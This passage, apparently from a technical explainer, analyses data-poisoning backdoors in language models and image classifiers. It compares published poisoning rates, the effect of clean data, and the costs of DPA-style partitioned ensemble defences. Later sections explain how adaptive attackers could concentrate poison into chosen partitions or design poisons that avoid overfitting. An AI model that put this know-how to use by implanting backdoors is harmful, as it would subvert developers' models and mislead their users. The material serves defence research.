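So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. The shorter length of the documents here, about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, does not explain the failures. The runs with 2,500 documents had slightly more poisoned tokens than those of Souly and colleagues, yet at most 1.4% of prompts triggered the command. The remaining explanations are that the behaviour is harder to learn, or that the clean training afterwards removed much of it. Souly and colleagues named both as open questions.

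The results neither confirm nor refute the claim that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents as models and datasets grow together. The last row gives averages over three runs, all with 100 billion tokens, in which larger models were much more vulnerable to the same documents. The other rows give single runs, in which the smaller models mostly had smaller datasets. Results also vary greatly by chance, and with the ordinary trigger, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% across three runs of the smallest model on about 500,000 poisoned documents.

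Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples, and the model never showed the behaviour the examples were meant to teach. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the model showed the behaviour on 72.0% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. They argue that the clean examples provide a contrast, because the poisoned examples alone don't indicate whether the behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task.

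The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another of their experiments, Gemma-3-4b-it showed a taught behaviour on 77.3% of triggered prompts when the dataset contained 600 poisoned examples, but on only 7.7% when a dataset of the same size contained 100.

The poisoned share of the data does matter for a model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on partly corrupted data. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. An attacker who wants to degrade a model in general therefore still has to poison more data as the dataset grows. The paper did not study backdoors.

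### How many parts 250 documents would require

The certified radii and the 250-document result come from separate lines of research. The calculation below, which appears in neither, applies DPA's theorem to the figures from Souly and colleagues.

Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents requires the winner to lead by about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 parts and a unanimous vote. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves at most 520 million tokens per base model, less than a tenth of the six billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' smallest training run.

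At 20 tokens per parameter, 520 million tokens suit a model with 26 million parameters. Five hundred such models have 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all takes about as much computation as running the single large model, but each would produce far worse text.

Unanimity is also unrealistic for most text. If the winning token leads by half of all votes, the defender needs 1,000 parts of 260 million tokens each. Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model, as Ghitu and Wicker did, would restore the quality and much of the agreement, but it does not help here because the attacker has poisoned the pretraining data.

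Certifying against the agent backdoor's 500,000 documents would be impractical. It would take at least a million parts, each with an average of at most 100,000 tokens from the 100-billion-token dataset.

### What changes as datasets grow

Larger datasets can help the defender if the attack size stays constant. The standard 12-billion-token dataset for the 600-million-parameter model divides into only 23 parts of 520 million tokens. The dataset for the largest model divides into 500 parts of that size, and the attack still used 250 documents. With 26 trillion tokens, 500 parts would have 52 billion tokens each, enough for base models with 2.6 billion parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

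Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the limit N/n can overtake a fixed attack size as the dataset grows, provided that n, the amount of data each base model needs, grows more slowly than N. For a fixed task such as sorting spam, n may stay the same while N grows. For general-purpose language models, developers use additional data to train better models, which raises the standard for an acceptable base model and therefore raises n. A single model trained on all 26 trillion tokens could have 1.3 trillion parameters, and few users would accept a model with 2.6 billion instead. If the defender insists that every base model match the best single model, n equals N and the ratio stays at one.

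### More than one poison per base model

DPA's proof must assume that a single document can control a base model's output, but known attacks need many more. Souly and colleagues could not implant their backdoor with 100 documents even in the smallest model they tested.

If a defender splits the 260 billion tokens into three parts, the certificate covers at most one inserted document. If 250 documents spread evenly, each base model would train on about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in every experiment. An attacker who could choose which parts the documents land in would need more than 200 documents, and perhaps 500, to take over two of the three models.

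With 43 parts, each base model would train on about six billion tokens, which is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The certificate would cover at most 21 poisoned documents. An attacker would need 2,200 to 5,500 to take over 22 of the 43 models, if each model takes 100 to 250. These estimates assume that the base models behave like the single models in the experiments. They may be too low for this backdoor, since models that write random gibberish would seldom vote for the same token.

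Wang and Feizi compared a single model with DPA on ImageNet. They altered a random set of training images and gave them all the same false label, then counted how often each method assigned that label to images with the trigger.

| Trigger | Altered images | Average per part with 16 parts | Single model | DPA, 3 parts | DPA, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 54.20% | 22.51% |
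| Large | 64 | 4 | 85.22% | 82.23% | 56.71% |
| Large | 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 90.78% | 83.50% |
| Large | 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.56% | 97.25% |
| One pixel | 384 | 24 | 0.52% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 80 | 67.36% | 15.45% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 240 | 80.89% | 75.04% | 2.13% |

Splitting the training data into 16 parts almost eliminated a one-pixel-trigger attack that altered 3,843 images, although the certificate covers at most four. Each part has about the same share of poisoned images as the full training set, so a lower share cannot explain the protection. Wang and Feizi attribute it to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which the attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays fixed. When there are only a few poisoned examples, a model can memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger on new images.

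The one-pixel results fit this account well, because success followed the number of poisoned examples per model much more closely than their share, as it did for language models. A single model with 1,281 poisoned images had a success rate of 67.36%. With three parts, each containing about 1,281 poisoned images, the rate was similar, at 75.04%, although the poisoned share of each part was three times as high.

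The experiment does not completely isolate the effect, because the base models were also narrower than the single model, and Wang and Feizi report success rates only for the vote, not for each base model. With 16 parts, the protection also lowered clean accuracy by 34 percentage points.

With the large trigger, the certificate's assumption is sometimes nearly correct. An average of two poisoned images per part, among about 80,000, changed the vote on 22.51% of images, and an average of eight changed it on 83.50%. With 384 poisoned images, splitting the data gave almost no protection.

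### Attackers who adapt

These success rates come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Wang and Feizi chose the images to alter at random, so the poison spread evenly over the parts. They also used a hash function with random weights, which makes it harder for an attacker to place images in chosen parts. DPA's certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash, but the extra protection seen in experiments may not hold.

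With 1,000 classes and base models that are right only 11% of the time, the winning class may have just a few of the 16 votes, so an attack that controls five base models could succeed on many images. Putting all 3,843 one-pixel images into five parts would give each part about 770 instead of 240. In the experiments, about 430 per model gave a success rate of 15.45%, and about 1,280 gave rates of 67% to 75%. The result of 2.13% could therefore rise considerably without a larger attack. Wang and Feizi suggest that attackers could also design poisons that avoid overfitting.

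The form of the poison can matter as much as the amount. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document using the same poisoning rate (0.1%), ordinary trigger and model size. The attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with one kind and 92.7% with the other. A defender who tested only the first kind might have concluded that a poisoning rate of 0.1% was nearly harmless.

Tests on the poison alone can mislead in the same way. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect until the researchers added clean data. Similarly, a published attack on preference data mostly failed against Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles, but nobody had adapted it to the ensembles' vote.

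A successful attack sets an upper limit on robustness, while a certificate sets a lower one. For the 16-part vote on ImageNet, the two limits are close for some inputs. No input is certified against more than four altered images, and an attack with 32 altered images changed the vote on more than a fifth of the test set. The attack's failure on the other inputs sets no limit, because a different set of 32 images might succeed.
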